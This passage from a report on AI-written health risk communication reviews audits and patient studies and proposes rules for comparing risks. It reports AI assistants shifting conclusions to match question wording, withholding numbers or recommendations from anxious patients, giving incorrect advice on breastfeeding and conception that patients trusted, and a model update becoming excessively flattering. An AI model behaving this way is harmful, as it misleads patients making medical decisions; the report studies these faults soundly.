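The effect was larger in conversations. The patient first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, and finally said they planned to accept or avoid the treatment. Agreement was 78.4% when both conversations were positive and 70.7% when one was positive and the other negative. A friend's story adds information as well as changing the tone, but one person's experience should hardly change how the model interprets clinical trials.

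Opposite wording changed the numbers in the answers less than it changed the conclusions. For each pair of answers, Yun and colleagues calculated the share of distinct numbers that appeared in both. Opposite wording lowered this share by 0.02 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible differences. An assistant can therefore give two patients much the same figures and lead them to different conclusions.

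An assistant's choice of reference risk may also depend on how the question is worded. It might compare a scan with natural background radiation for a patient who asks whether it is safe, and with hundreds of chest X-rays for one who asks whether it is dangerous, and both comparisons could be correct. The study didn't test this, but it would be easy to do so with the same pairs of questions.

### Patients who fear an operation

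A patient's anxiety might influence a model's answer even when the question is the same. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) studied 67 patients with brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Surgeons can treat an aneurysm before it bursts, but treatment has its own risks, so the decision depends on comparing those with the risk of a burst. A team of specialists had recommended observation for 49 of the patients and treatment for 18.

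The researchers described each aneurysm case to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Thinking in four ways: as a clinician would, as a calm patient would, as a patient afraid of treatment would, and as a patient afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated would. The medical facts were the same in all four versions. Each model answered every version five times, and the researchers recorded its most frequent recommendation.

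When a clinician seemed to be asking, every model made a definite recommendation in every case. Claude gave no definite recommendation in 4 of the 67 cases when a calm patient asked, and in 13 when the patient feared treatment. ChatGPT did so at most once, but the treatment it recommended changed with who was asking. It recommended clipping, which requires opening the skull, in 17 cases for the clinician but only 8 for the calm patient. For the calm patient, it more often chose coiling, which reaches the aneurysm through a blood vessel.

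Narayan and colleagues criticise Claude's reluctance because anxious patients need clear guidance. But leaving a finely balanced decision to the patient and the specialists can be appropriate, as long as the answer sets out both risks. The study doesn't show whether the answers did this, since it classified their recommendations and style but did not check any risk figures.

Adding anxiety to the patient's account moved a recommendation away from the specialists' choice 18 times and towards it 10 times. The researchers treat this as a sign that anxiety makes the advice worse, but the evidence is weak. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The specialists' choice is also not the only reasonable one, since a patient's strong fear of an operation can be a good reason to prefer a less invasive treatment.

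The style of the answers changed more clearly. When the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone, 85% of Gemini's answers opened with an expression of empathy, compared with 40% when the patient feared treatment. The researchers worry that these answers combined empathy with unusual confidence. Gemini used more confident words and fewer hedging words per 100 words than any other model, but its answers were short. They averaged about 1.4 confident words when the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone and 1.1 when the patient feared treatment, with about one hedging word in each. Patients would probably notice the empathy, but few would notice such a small difference in wording.

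### How far the audits apply to comparisons

Newer versions have replaced all the commercial models in these audits. Only three of the audits include models from late 2025 or 2026.

| Audit | What it tested | Commercial models, all now superseded |
|---|---|---|
| Rebitschek and colleagues | Numbers and evidence in answers about screening | GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Accuracy of whole answers about scans | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Mistral Large 2 |
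| Jackson and colleagues | Turning words into numbers | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Ahamed and colleagues | Keeping numbers in a summary | GPT-4, GPT-5 |
| Yun and colleagues | Same conclusion for opposite questions | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | Turning numbers into words | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Same advice for calm and anxious patients | Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Thinking |

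Some of the faults have probably become rarer. GPT-5.4 was far better than the smaller models at putting likelihood phrases in order, and a current model should be at least as good. Other faults may depend less on ability. GPT-5 and GPT-4 both left out the numbers, although both could include them when prompted to. A more capable model will also leave them out if its answers still reflect the assumption that patients don't want numbers.

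A comparison is also harder than any one of these tasks, because both sides have to be right. With the explicit prompt, ChatGPT kept 90% of the individual numbers. If it kept each number in a comparison at the same rate, and the two were independent, it would keep both 81% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since an assistant that gives one risk may be more likely to give the other. The answer would also need to keep the outcome, population, period and amount of exposure for each side.

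None of the audits tested how a model chooses the reference risk. An assistant could state the risk of an anaesthetic correctly, describe its certainty well and give calm and anxious patients the same answer, but still mislead them by comparing that risk with the risk of a skydive.

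## Studies of people who read or use AI health answers

Audits of a language model's answers don't measure whether patients misread the good ones or trust the bad ones. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* is the study of readers closest to the question of how dangerous a scan is. Between December 2024 and March 2025, researchers gave 328 patients in radiology waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon two answers each to one of five questions about radiation. ChatGPT-3.5 had written one answer, and the other came from the website of an institution such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The patients didn't know which was which.

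### What patients preferred

The patients rated both answers from 1 to 7. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of ChatGPT's advantage. This estimate comes from a statistical model, so it differs slightly from the gap between the averages.

| Statement | ChatGPT | Institution | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the answer | 5.7 | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| I trust the information | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
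| The answer is reassuring | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| The text is understandable | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.27 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Only about a third of patients confidently recognised ChatGPT's answer as AI-written, so their opinion of AI probably had little effect on the preference.

Their comments suggest they wanted more detail and a warmer tone. The institutional answers drew 57 complaints of being superficial and 19 of being impersonal, compared with 10 and 6 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers drew 16 complaints of being too long, but length didn't seem to lower satisfaction much. ChatGPT's largest lead in satisfaction was on the question of how radiation can treat cancer, where its answer was nine times as long as the institution's. It had almost no lead on the one question where the institution's answer was also long and addressed a worried patient directly. The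 researchers couldn't separate the effects of length, tone and structure.

The order of the answers may have affected the size of ChatGPT's lead. Of the 328 patients, 278 used paper forms, which always put the institution's answer first for three questions and ChatGPT's first for the other two. ChatGPT's average satisfaction score was higher on all five questions, so order alone can't explain the preference. But it led by 1.2 and 1.3 points on the two questions where its answer usually came first, and by only 0.1 to 0.9 points on the others. One patient suspected that the institution's answer seemed too simple only because it followed a more detailed one.

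### What the answers contained

The patients gave their opinions of the answers, but the study did not check whether the answers were correct. The answers show that patients can rate an answer highly even when its information about a risk is poor.

Only one of the ten answers gives an absolute risk. The IAEA's text on procedures that doctors guide with live X-ray images gives the risk of skin injury as 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT's answer to the same question lists six possible effects, including radiation sickness, infertility and tumours, without giving a probability for any of them. Patients were more satisfied with ChatGPT's answer (5.6 against 4.7) and found it more reassuring. The IAEA's answer was only three sentences long and gave no figure for cancer, so this result doesn't show that patients dislike numbers. But it would give an assistant trained to earn high ratings no reason to include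 the number.

Another question came from a 36-year-old who had undergone several CT scans, three nuclear stress tests (heart scans that use a radioactive tracer) and some X-rays. The patient asked for a plain explanation of whether this was a lot of radiation. ChatGPT gave typical doses: 0.1 mSv for a chest X-ray, around 10 mSv for a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, and 5 to 15 mSv for a stress test. It didn't add them up or explain how they affected the chance of cancer. The closest it came to answering was to say that medical doses generally stay "within safe limits".

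By the FDA's ratio of risk to dose, the three stress tests alone would add a risk of fatal cancer between about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 440. The institution's answer didn't include such a figure either. The institution told the patient that the dose from one of the scans was extremely low compared with the national average for that scan. It also said that nobody had proved that such small amounts of radiation cause harm, which is weak reassurance because a direct test would need millions of people.

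ChatGPT's answer on breastfeeding has a more serious fault. Asked whether mothers need to stop after a CT scan with iodine contrast, a dye that makes some tissues easier to see, ChatGPT wrote that the usual recommendation is to pause for a short period. The institution's answer, from Yale, cited guidelines from the American College of Radiology, which considers the contrast safe for mother and baby. It offered a 24-hour pause only to mothers who were still worried. The University of Wisconsin–Madison also considers it safe to continue, and helpfully adds that the amount a baby would get through breast milk is less than 1% of the dose doctors would recommend for an infant having a scan. This compares doses, but the comparison is well matched because both doses are of the same substance and for an infant.

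Patients nevertheless rated ChatGPT's advice to pause breastfeeding as more reassuring than Yale's statement that the contrast is safe (5.5 versus 4.5). Yale's offer of a pause may have made the risk sound real, or taking a precaution may feel safer. A mother who followed ChatGPT's advice would interrupt breastfeeding for no medical reason, and a mother who couldn't pause might put off a scan she needed.

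The last of these questions was how long a couple should wait to conceive after X-ray examinations that exposed the ovaries or testes. The institution answered that they don't need to wait, because the doses are too small to affect fertility or a later pregnancy. ChatGPT recommended waiting one to three months for women and two to three for men, and attributed this advice to the International Commission on Radiological Protection. ChatGPT's answer said the advice was for "significant radiation doses", but it applied the advice to ordinary X-rays, which involve much smaller doses. Patients trusted ChatGPT's answer more than the institution's correct one (5.4 to 4.2).

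A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes than ChatGPT-3.5, which was already old when the patients read its answers. But how well patients can spot a mistake doesn't depend on which model made it.

### Why experts disagreed with patients

Some of the same researchers had already tested these answers on experts, in a study published in *Radiology* in 2024. Twelve radiologists, medical physicists and radiographers rated answers to 12 questions, including the five that patients later saw. Overall, they rated ChatGPT's answers and the institutions' answers about equally. According to a conference poster on the European Society of Radiology's website, the researchers chose the five questions for patients from those on which the experts had differed least.

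The averages for satisfaction show where the two groups disagreed:

| Question | Experts: institution | Experts: ChatGPT | Patients: institution | Patients: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of X-ray-guided procedures | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| How radiation can treat cancer | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Radiation from many past scans | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Breastfeeding after contrast | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
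| Waiting before pregnancy | 5.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Experts and patients both preferred ChatGPT's answers on the first two questions, where the institutions' answers were very short. The two groups disagreed most on the pregnancy question, where ChatGPT's answer contradicted the institution's. With only 12 experts, a difference on any one question could be partly chance, but the 2.6-point gap on that question is large.

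The simplest explanation is that experts could compare the answers with what they already knew. They rated the scientific adequacy of ChatGPT's answer about pregnancy at 4.0 and the institution's at 5.5. A patient who doesn't know whether a wait is necessary can judge only how the answer reads, and ChatGPT's answer sounds careful and names an international authority. The experts also recognised ChatGPT's style far more often than patients did, which may have made them stricter.

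The two groups also disagreed about clarity. Experts rated ChatGPT's answer about past scans 4.2 for how well the public would understand it, but patients rated it 6.0. Experts may underestimate how much patients understand. Or the experts may be right, if patients found every sentence easy to read but still did not know how much 10 mSv matters.

Crimì, Sussan and D'Alessandro, three radiologists in Padua, had objected in *ChatGPT versus Radiology Institutional Websites* that the 2024 study left out the people who would use the answers. They suggested that patients might see a difference where experts had not. The researchers replied that they had to check the answers for accuracy before showing them to patients. Both sides had a point, since experts are better judges of whether an answer is correct and only patients can show what they take from it. Neither study tested what patients took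 from the answers.

Other research also suggests that people without medical training find it hard to recognise a wrong answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 non-experts to evaluate answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, according to the later journal version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

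A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more harmful. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations improved lay people's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. If these percentages are on the same scale, explanations help lay people on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice.

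### From a correct model to a correct decision

People can reach the wrong conclusion even when the model they use is accurate. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or the National Health Service website.

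Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a condition on the doctors' list appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

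With GPT-4o, the rate fell by 29 percentage points between the first two stages and by at least 31 between the last two. Compared with people who had a model to help them, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The first loss happened partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant supplied more details later in 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

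The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Listing so few conditions also lowered their scores, because an answer needed only one correct condition to get credit.

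The gap was smaller for decisions about what to do. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases on average, and people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The models' own errors accounted for much of the problem here.

A conversation about a risk could go wrong at the same points. Someone who asks about a CT scan may not mention that they are 25 or have already had six, and the assistant may not ask. If the answer gives both a 1 in 2,000 risk of fatal cancer and a comparison with 500 chest X-rays, the person may remember only the X-rays. These examples are extrapolations, because the scenarios asked participants to identify illnesses and choose care, not to judge the size of a risk.

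The study also casts doubt on two ways of testing an assistant without real users. Models could score above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded in the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Simulated readers could be just as unreliable for testing how people understand a risk comparison.

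All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but the researchers are unsure whether gains on medical tests will carry over to real users. The participants also had no real symptoms, so they may have taken less care than a sick person would.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many assistants carry a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better. They divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the short warning. The other four also read cards describing risks of language models, each with an example of a faulty health conversation. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work.

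Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and answered questions about trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 with the short warning and 2.73 with the fuller warnings. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. The fuller warnings also made people less likely to prefer an AI to a search engine for medical questions, but had no clear effect when people wanted company.

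The cards didn't appear to make people more confident about deciding when to use an AI, which the researchers had also hoped for. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining how the models work didn't help either.

These averages hide differences between people. Among those who saw only the short warning, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Only people who already understood the models well became more confident, and people who dislike demanding thought became less confident. The knowledge test had only two questions, so it measured what people knew only roughly.

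Lower trust doesn't show better judgment here, because the study didn't ask participants to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who now distrusted every answer would have counted as a success. Reading about several AI failures just before a question about trust may also have hinted at the expected response. Every group saw at least the short warning, so the study can't show whether that warning has any effect.

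The participants' comments are more informative about what a warning can teach. One participant said some replies on the cards had seemed fine until they read on the card what was wrong with them. Many others concluded that they should verify important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. A warning about risk comparisons could name a specific check, such as asking for the chance of harm with and without the scan. Zhou and colleagues recommend linking warnings to concrete steps like this, but they haven't tested it.

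### Ratings, decisions and comprehension

Studies that ask people whether they understood an answer usually measure how well people think they understood it. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (2026) reports two randomized online experiments, with 500 people each, about software that treats insomnia or nicotine dependence. People who read explanations simplified by a language model reported a greater improvement in their understanding than people who read the manufacturers' originals. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether readers understood the information correctly. The Japanese experiment on radiation in food had already shown that people can feel informed without answering questions more accurately.

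ChatGPT's advice to pause breastfeeding briefly after receiving contrast shows how much a study's result can depend on what it measures. Patients' ratings show that they liked the answer. In a comprehension test, a mother would get full marks for saying that the answer recommends a short pause. Observing her decision would show that she stopped breastfeeding unnecessarily, but not why. She might believe that the contrast often harms babies, or she might know that harm is very unlikely and prefer to take no chances.

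To tell whether she has a mistaken belief about the risk or is making a cautious choice based on a correct one, researchers would have to ask her how many babies out of 1,000 she thinks the contrast would harm if their mothers kept breastfeeding. A mistaken belief calls for a better explanation, but a cautious choice may need no correction. None of these studies asked people a question like that after they had read an AI-written risk comparison, and it seems no other published study has either.

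## Written standards for health communicators and AI models

There is no direct evidence of what people take from an AI's risk comparisons, so anyone who wants to improve them has to start from existing rules. Health organisations have detailed rules for presenting a single risk, but they disagree about comparing it with other hazards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general honesty rules for their models that prohibit some misleading comparisons, but neither company appears to have a rule about comparing risks.

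### Rules for presenting a risk

The shared decision making guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells health professionals to describe risks in numbers where they can, to give absolute risks rather than relative ones, and to state the time period if it matters. When comparing two risks, they should use the same denominator, such as 7 in 100 and 20 in 100 rather than 1 in 14 and 1 in 5. They should also give both the positive and negative versions of a figure (treatment works for 97 out of 100 people and fails for 3), and explain how it applies to the patient and how uncertain it is.

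The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British organisation, gives nearly the same advice to people who write health information. It also wants them to put a number beside every "rare" or "common".

NICE wrote its guideline for conversations between patients and professionals. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee extends the same principles to phone and video calls but also asks for research on remote discussions. Applying the principles to a chatbot extends them further, to conversations that don't involve a professional.

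Other expert advice differs from NICE's on points that affect comparisons. Trevena and colleagues wrote their 2013 guide for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), quality criteria for leaflets and websites that help patients choose between options. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* includes a table of recommended formats.

| Question | NICE | Trevena and colleagues | *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* |
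|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages or "10 in 100"? | "10 in 100" | Either, but percentages may be easier for comparing two separate risks | Either |
| Add a label such as "high risk"? | Warns that people interpret words like "rare" differently | Only with care | Yes, beside the number |
| Compare with other hazards? | No recommendation | Yes, with other causes of death | Only to persuade |

The disagreement about percentages probably matters little for common risks. For a very rare risk, 1 in 100,000 looks easier to read than 0.001%, though Trevena and colleagues suspect that percentages below 1 mainly cause trouble when people have to convert them.

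Labels are useful because few people know whether a 7% chance of breast cancer is high or low. It is high over five years and low over a lifetime. But Trevena and colleagues describe a study in which labels such as "abnormal" changed people's perceptions and intentions more than the test numbers alone did, and they caution that it can be unclear whether such changes are appropriate. The same doubt applies to the "very low risk" label in the Covid-19 vaccine trial. An assistant could often replace the label with the fact behind it, such as the average risk for women of the same age.

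### Rules for comparing hazards

Trevena and colleagues recommend comparisons with other causes of death mainly for screening and prevention. They suggest showing the patient's chance of dying over the next ten years from the disease, from other major causes and from all causes together.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people like the patient, 4 will die of a particular cancer over ten years and 96 will die of other causes. A test that halves deaths from the cancer would lower total deaths from 100 to 98. The patient can see that the test prevents half of the cancer deaths and that most of the risk of dying comes from other causes. The figures are comparable because they all count deaths among the same people over the same ten years.

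*Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* lists comparisons with heart disease, diabetes or car accidents as suitable only for persuading people to change their behaviour, not for helping them choose between medical options. Its reason is that such comparisons help people decide where to spend their limited time, energy and money, but that sounds more like informing a decision than persuading. It also warns that people may find the comparison condescending and reject the information, citing Covello, who co-wrote the 1988 ranking.

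People who write patient decision aids seem to leave out comparisons between risks. Richter, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, examined 198 Dutch decision aids available in 2021. None of them, including the three about anaesthesia, compared a risk with other risks or with other people's risks. Most gave absolute risks (152) and stated the group they applied to (143), but only 68 stated the period. In 149 aids, at least one passage described a risk only in words.

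This count records what the writers did but doesn't measure what works best. All 198 aids described the patient's options, so they already covered the choice that mattered most to the patient, and the writers may have seen no need to add anything else. An assistant also gets questions that decision aids don't have to answer, such as direct requests to compare two unrelated hazards.

European food safety advice is broader. Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021), in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, reviewed research for the European Commission, which was preparing a common plan for explaining food risks. Their brief included what makes a risk acceptable to the public, and the confusion between a hazard, which can cause harm, and a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. The alarm over processed meat is an example of this confusion.

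Maxim and colleagues also found that the research they reviewed on raising "awareness" and "understanding" lacked formal definitions of either word. This is a serious gap, because people can feel informed without understanding. Their advice is mainly for public bodies and would not cover an AI company, because companies and campaigners may have other motives when they describe a risk.

The evidence behind this advice is also uneven. Coyle, Gillies and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, looked for the best way to explain risks to people deciding whether to join a trial. They found only seven studies, all about hypothetical trials, and the results conflicted. Numbers looked promising, particularly in the form "10 in 100", but no format was clearly best.

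### Rules for AI models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version contains several rules relevant to risk comparisons (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has updated the document at least twice since then, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how to handle false premises, which could matter if a patient asks why driving is more dangerous than surgery.

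The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by "selective emphasis" or by concealing relevant facts. This would cover an assistant that compared an anaesthetic with a skydive to talk a patient out of an operation. It is less clear whether the rule covers an assistant that chose the skydive only because the numbers were close. The rule against lying has a similar gap, because it covers omissions only when the assistant deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding, and most bad comparisons are probably accidental.

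OpenAI also bans white lies. In its example of a violation, a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and the assistant promises that she will. OpenAI explains that the model lied to reduce the user's anxiety. An assistant that told a nervous patient "you'll be completely fine" would be doing the same.

Another rule requires that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring assistants to treat calm and anxious patients alike. But an assistant might not break it by giving one patient a soothing comparison and the other a frightening one, as long as both were true.

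OpenAI tells the assistant to mention doubts that would or should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake could cause serious harm. By default, the assistant should express its own uncertainty in words instead of percentages. For quantities it isn't sure of, it should use round numbers or ranges. A model could easily misapply the rule about words to medical risks, for example by replacing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from an anaesthetic with "very unlikely". That number describes how often anaesthetics kill, not how much the assistant doubts its answer, so the rule doesn't cover it.

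OpenAI wants its assistant to leave personal decisions to the user. In its example of a user asking whether to end a relationship, the assistant begins the good answer by saying that only the user can decide, and in the bad answer it tells them to move on. But OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid false neutrality and answer clearly when a question has a clear answer. Applied to risks, this means the assistant should say which of two risks is larger if the evidence shows it, and let the person decide whether to take either.

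A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models can explicitly override the rule against misleading users, although using the model to mislead people may violate OpenAI's usage policies.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude not to tell white lies or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also asks Claude to convey how confident it is and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The warning about technically true statements describes the typical bad risk comparison better than anything in OpenAI's rules. But like those rules, it is mainly about deception, and a model can mislead people without trying to.

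*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Claude's honesty matters partly because of Claude's influence on society. That influence is a good reason to hold an assistant to a stricter standard than a doctor who reuses a favourite analogy, since the assistant may repeat the same analogy to thousands of people.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, which the *Model Spec* prohibited. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests to measure how well they do.

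### Six rules for comparing risks

The rules below are a proposal for assistants. They combine the health advice on single risks with the AI companies' rules on honesty, and fill some of the gaps between them.

1. Give the absolute risk first, and state the group and the period or exposure it applies to. This rule has the best evidence. In trials cited by Trevena and colleagues, patients whose decision aids included numerical estimates were about 1.7 times as likely to judge their risk accurately as patients who didn't get such estimates. The Japanese food experiment points the same way.
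2. Use a matched comparison if there is one. For a scan, this is usually the patient's risk with and without it. Freeman ranked this kind of comparison first, and people in the New Jersey focus groups asked to compare like with like. That is expert opinion and preference, and no trial seems to have shown that people understand matched comparisons better.
3. If the two sides don't match, explain what difference that makes. The comparison of Covid-19 vaccine clots with the contraceptive pill's, for example, needed a warning that most of the pill's clots are less dangerous. Merely adding "of course, these risks are different" could make things worse, by working like the inoculation in the repeated asbestos trial.
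4. Keep the uncertainty of both figures. The case for this rule rests more on honesty than on proven benefits. According to Trevena and colleagues, showing that an estimate is imprecise hardly changes how large a risk seems but makes patients worry more, and nobody had yet tested the effect on real medical decisions.
5. Don't suggest that a risk is acceptable because another is larger. The conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. Leaving it unsaid may not be enough, since readers in one of Johnson's experiments inferred it anyway. Including both a larger and a smaller risk, in line with Sandman's check, may help.
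6. Give calm and anxious people the same figures and the same comparison. The tone can differ. This rule addresses a known fault, since the models that Jackson and colleagues tested were much less likely to give a number when the patient sounded anxious.

### Is a general anaesthetic more dangerous than driving to the hospital?

The available figures don't support the claim, which patients sometimes hear, that the drive to the hospital is more dangerous than the anaesthetic. The anaesthetic and surgery figures in the table come from the Royal College of Anaesthetists, and the yearly road figures come from the protocol of the Covid-19 vaccine trial. The daily road figures are the yearly ones divided by 365.

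| Exposure | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|
| One general anaesthetic | 10 |
| Complications of the surgery | 140 |
| A year of road travel, United States | 120 |
| A year of road travel, Britain | 26 |
| A day of road travel, United States | 0.33 |
| A day of road travel, Britain | 0.07 |

If the drive is about as risky as an average day of road travel, the anaesthetic is about 30 times as likely as the drive to kill an American and 140 times as likely to kill a Briton. The road figures only roughly estimate the risk of one car journey, because they include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists and average the deaths over everyone, including people who rarely travel.

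Spiegelhalter and Pearson's figures also imply that the anaesthetic is more dangerous than the drive, unless the drive is very long. The anaesthetic carries the same risk as 60 miles on a motorbike, and a car is much safer per mile. For children, the Royal College's lowest estimate is 1 death in a million anaesthetics, which is still 3 times the average daily road risk in America and 14 times that in Britain.

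It is easy to reverse a risk comparison by mistake when the two numbers cover different amounts of exposure, even if both are correct. A year of road travel kills 120 in a million Americans and an anaesthetic kills 10 in a million patients, so driving looks 12 times as dangerous. But the patient is making only one journey, which is less risky than the anaesthetic.

A poor reply might be: "No, you're far more likely to die in a car crash on the way there. Anaesthetics are extremely safe, so there's nothing to worry about."

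A better reply for a British patient would be:

> About 1 in 100,000 people who have a general anaesthetic die from it, and the other 99,999 don't. That is a higher risk than an ordinary drive, and about the same as four or five months of average road travel in Britain. These are rough averages, and your own risks depend on your health, the operation and the journey. Complications of surgery kill more patients than the anaesthetic does, about 14 in 100,000. Your anaesthetist can tell you your own risks and whether you have other options.

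The poor reply gets the order of the risks wrong, contains no figure the patient could check, and ends by telling them how to feel. It could also discourage them from asking whether they need a general anaesthetic.

The better reply gives the risk before comparing it with anything. It puts the figure both ways, as NICE recommends, and uses the same denominator throughout. Comparing the risk with months of road travel gives the patient a sense of scale without labelling the risk as small. An American would reach the same risk in about one month of road travel, so an assistant that doesn't know where the patient lives should say which country it has assumed. OpenAI recommends a similar approach when a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The assistant guesses that the user means the city in New York, says so and offers to correct the guess.

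The reply mentions surgery in case the patient really wants to know whether they will survive the operation. It also mentions other options because the drive has little bearing on the decision. Staying off the road doesn't remove the risk of an anaesthetic, and a patient who has a local anaesthetic still has to get to the hospital.

### Length, reassurance and refusing to compare

Some people will find the better reply too long, at about 100 words. The assistant could offer the details separately and begin with fewer than 30: "Yes. About 1 in 100,000 people die from a general anaesthetic, which is a higher risk than an ordinary drive. Complications of surgery kill about 14 in 100,000." This leaves out how the risk varies between patients, so it suits a quick question better than a decision about an operation. Leaving out numbers doesn't always shorten an answer, as the replies to anxious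 prompts in the study by Jackson and colleagues showed.

Many people struggle with numbers of any kind, which is a harder problem. PIF reports that 6 in 10 people aged 16 to 65 can't understand health information that requires numeracy skills. Four of the Dutch decision aids were developed with patients who have limited health literacy, and all four either described risks only in words or left them out. Those patients may have had good reasons to prefer this, but the count doesn't show whether they understood the risks. For readers like them, the assistant could give only the main figure, or describe 100,000 people as enough to fill a large stadium. Researchers would need to test either version with these readers.

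Wanting reassurance is reasonable, and an assistant can often give it truthfully, without a false comparison with driving. It can acknowledge that many people are nervous before an operation, explain that an anaesthetist will monitor the patient throughout, and mention the 99,999 survivors before the one death. If a patient doesn't want any figures, the assistant should respect that, but it shouldn't promise that nothing will go wrong. Reassurance can also do harm when the risk is larger than the patient thinks, because it may stop them from asking a question that could change their treatment.

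The third objection is that a cautious assistant might refuse to compare different risks, which can also mislead. A patient who asks about the drive and is told that the two risks "can't be compared" may keep believing that the drive is more dangerous. OpenAI ranks a correct but hedged answer above no answer, which seems right here. The rules above therefore allow comparisons of unrelated risks, particularly when someone asks for one. If one of the risks has no reliable figure, as when loneliness is compared to smoking 15 cigarettes a day, the assistant can still say which risk the evidence suggests is larger.

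## How to test a model's risk comparisons

Even if a company writes all six of those rules into its assistant's instructions, it won't know whether the assistant follows them without testing it. Existing tests of health answers mostly measure other things.

### What current health tests measure

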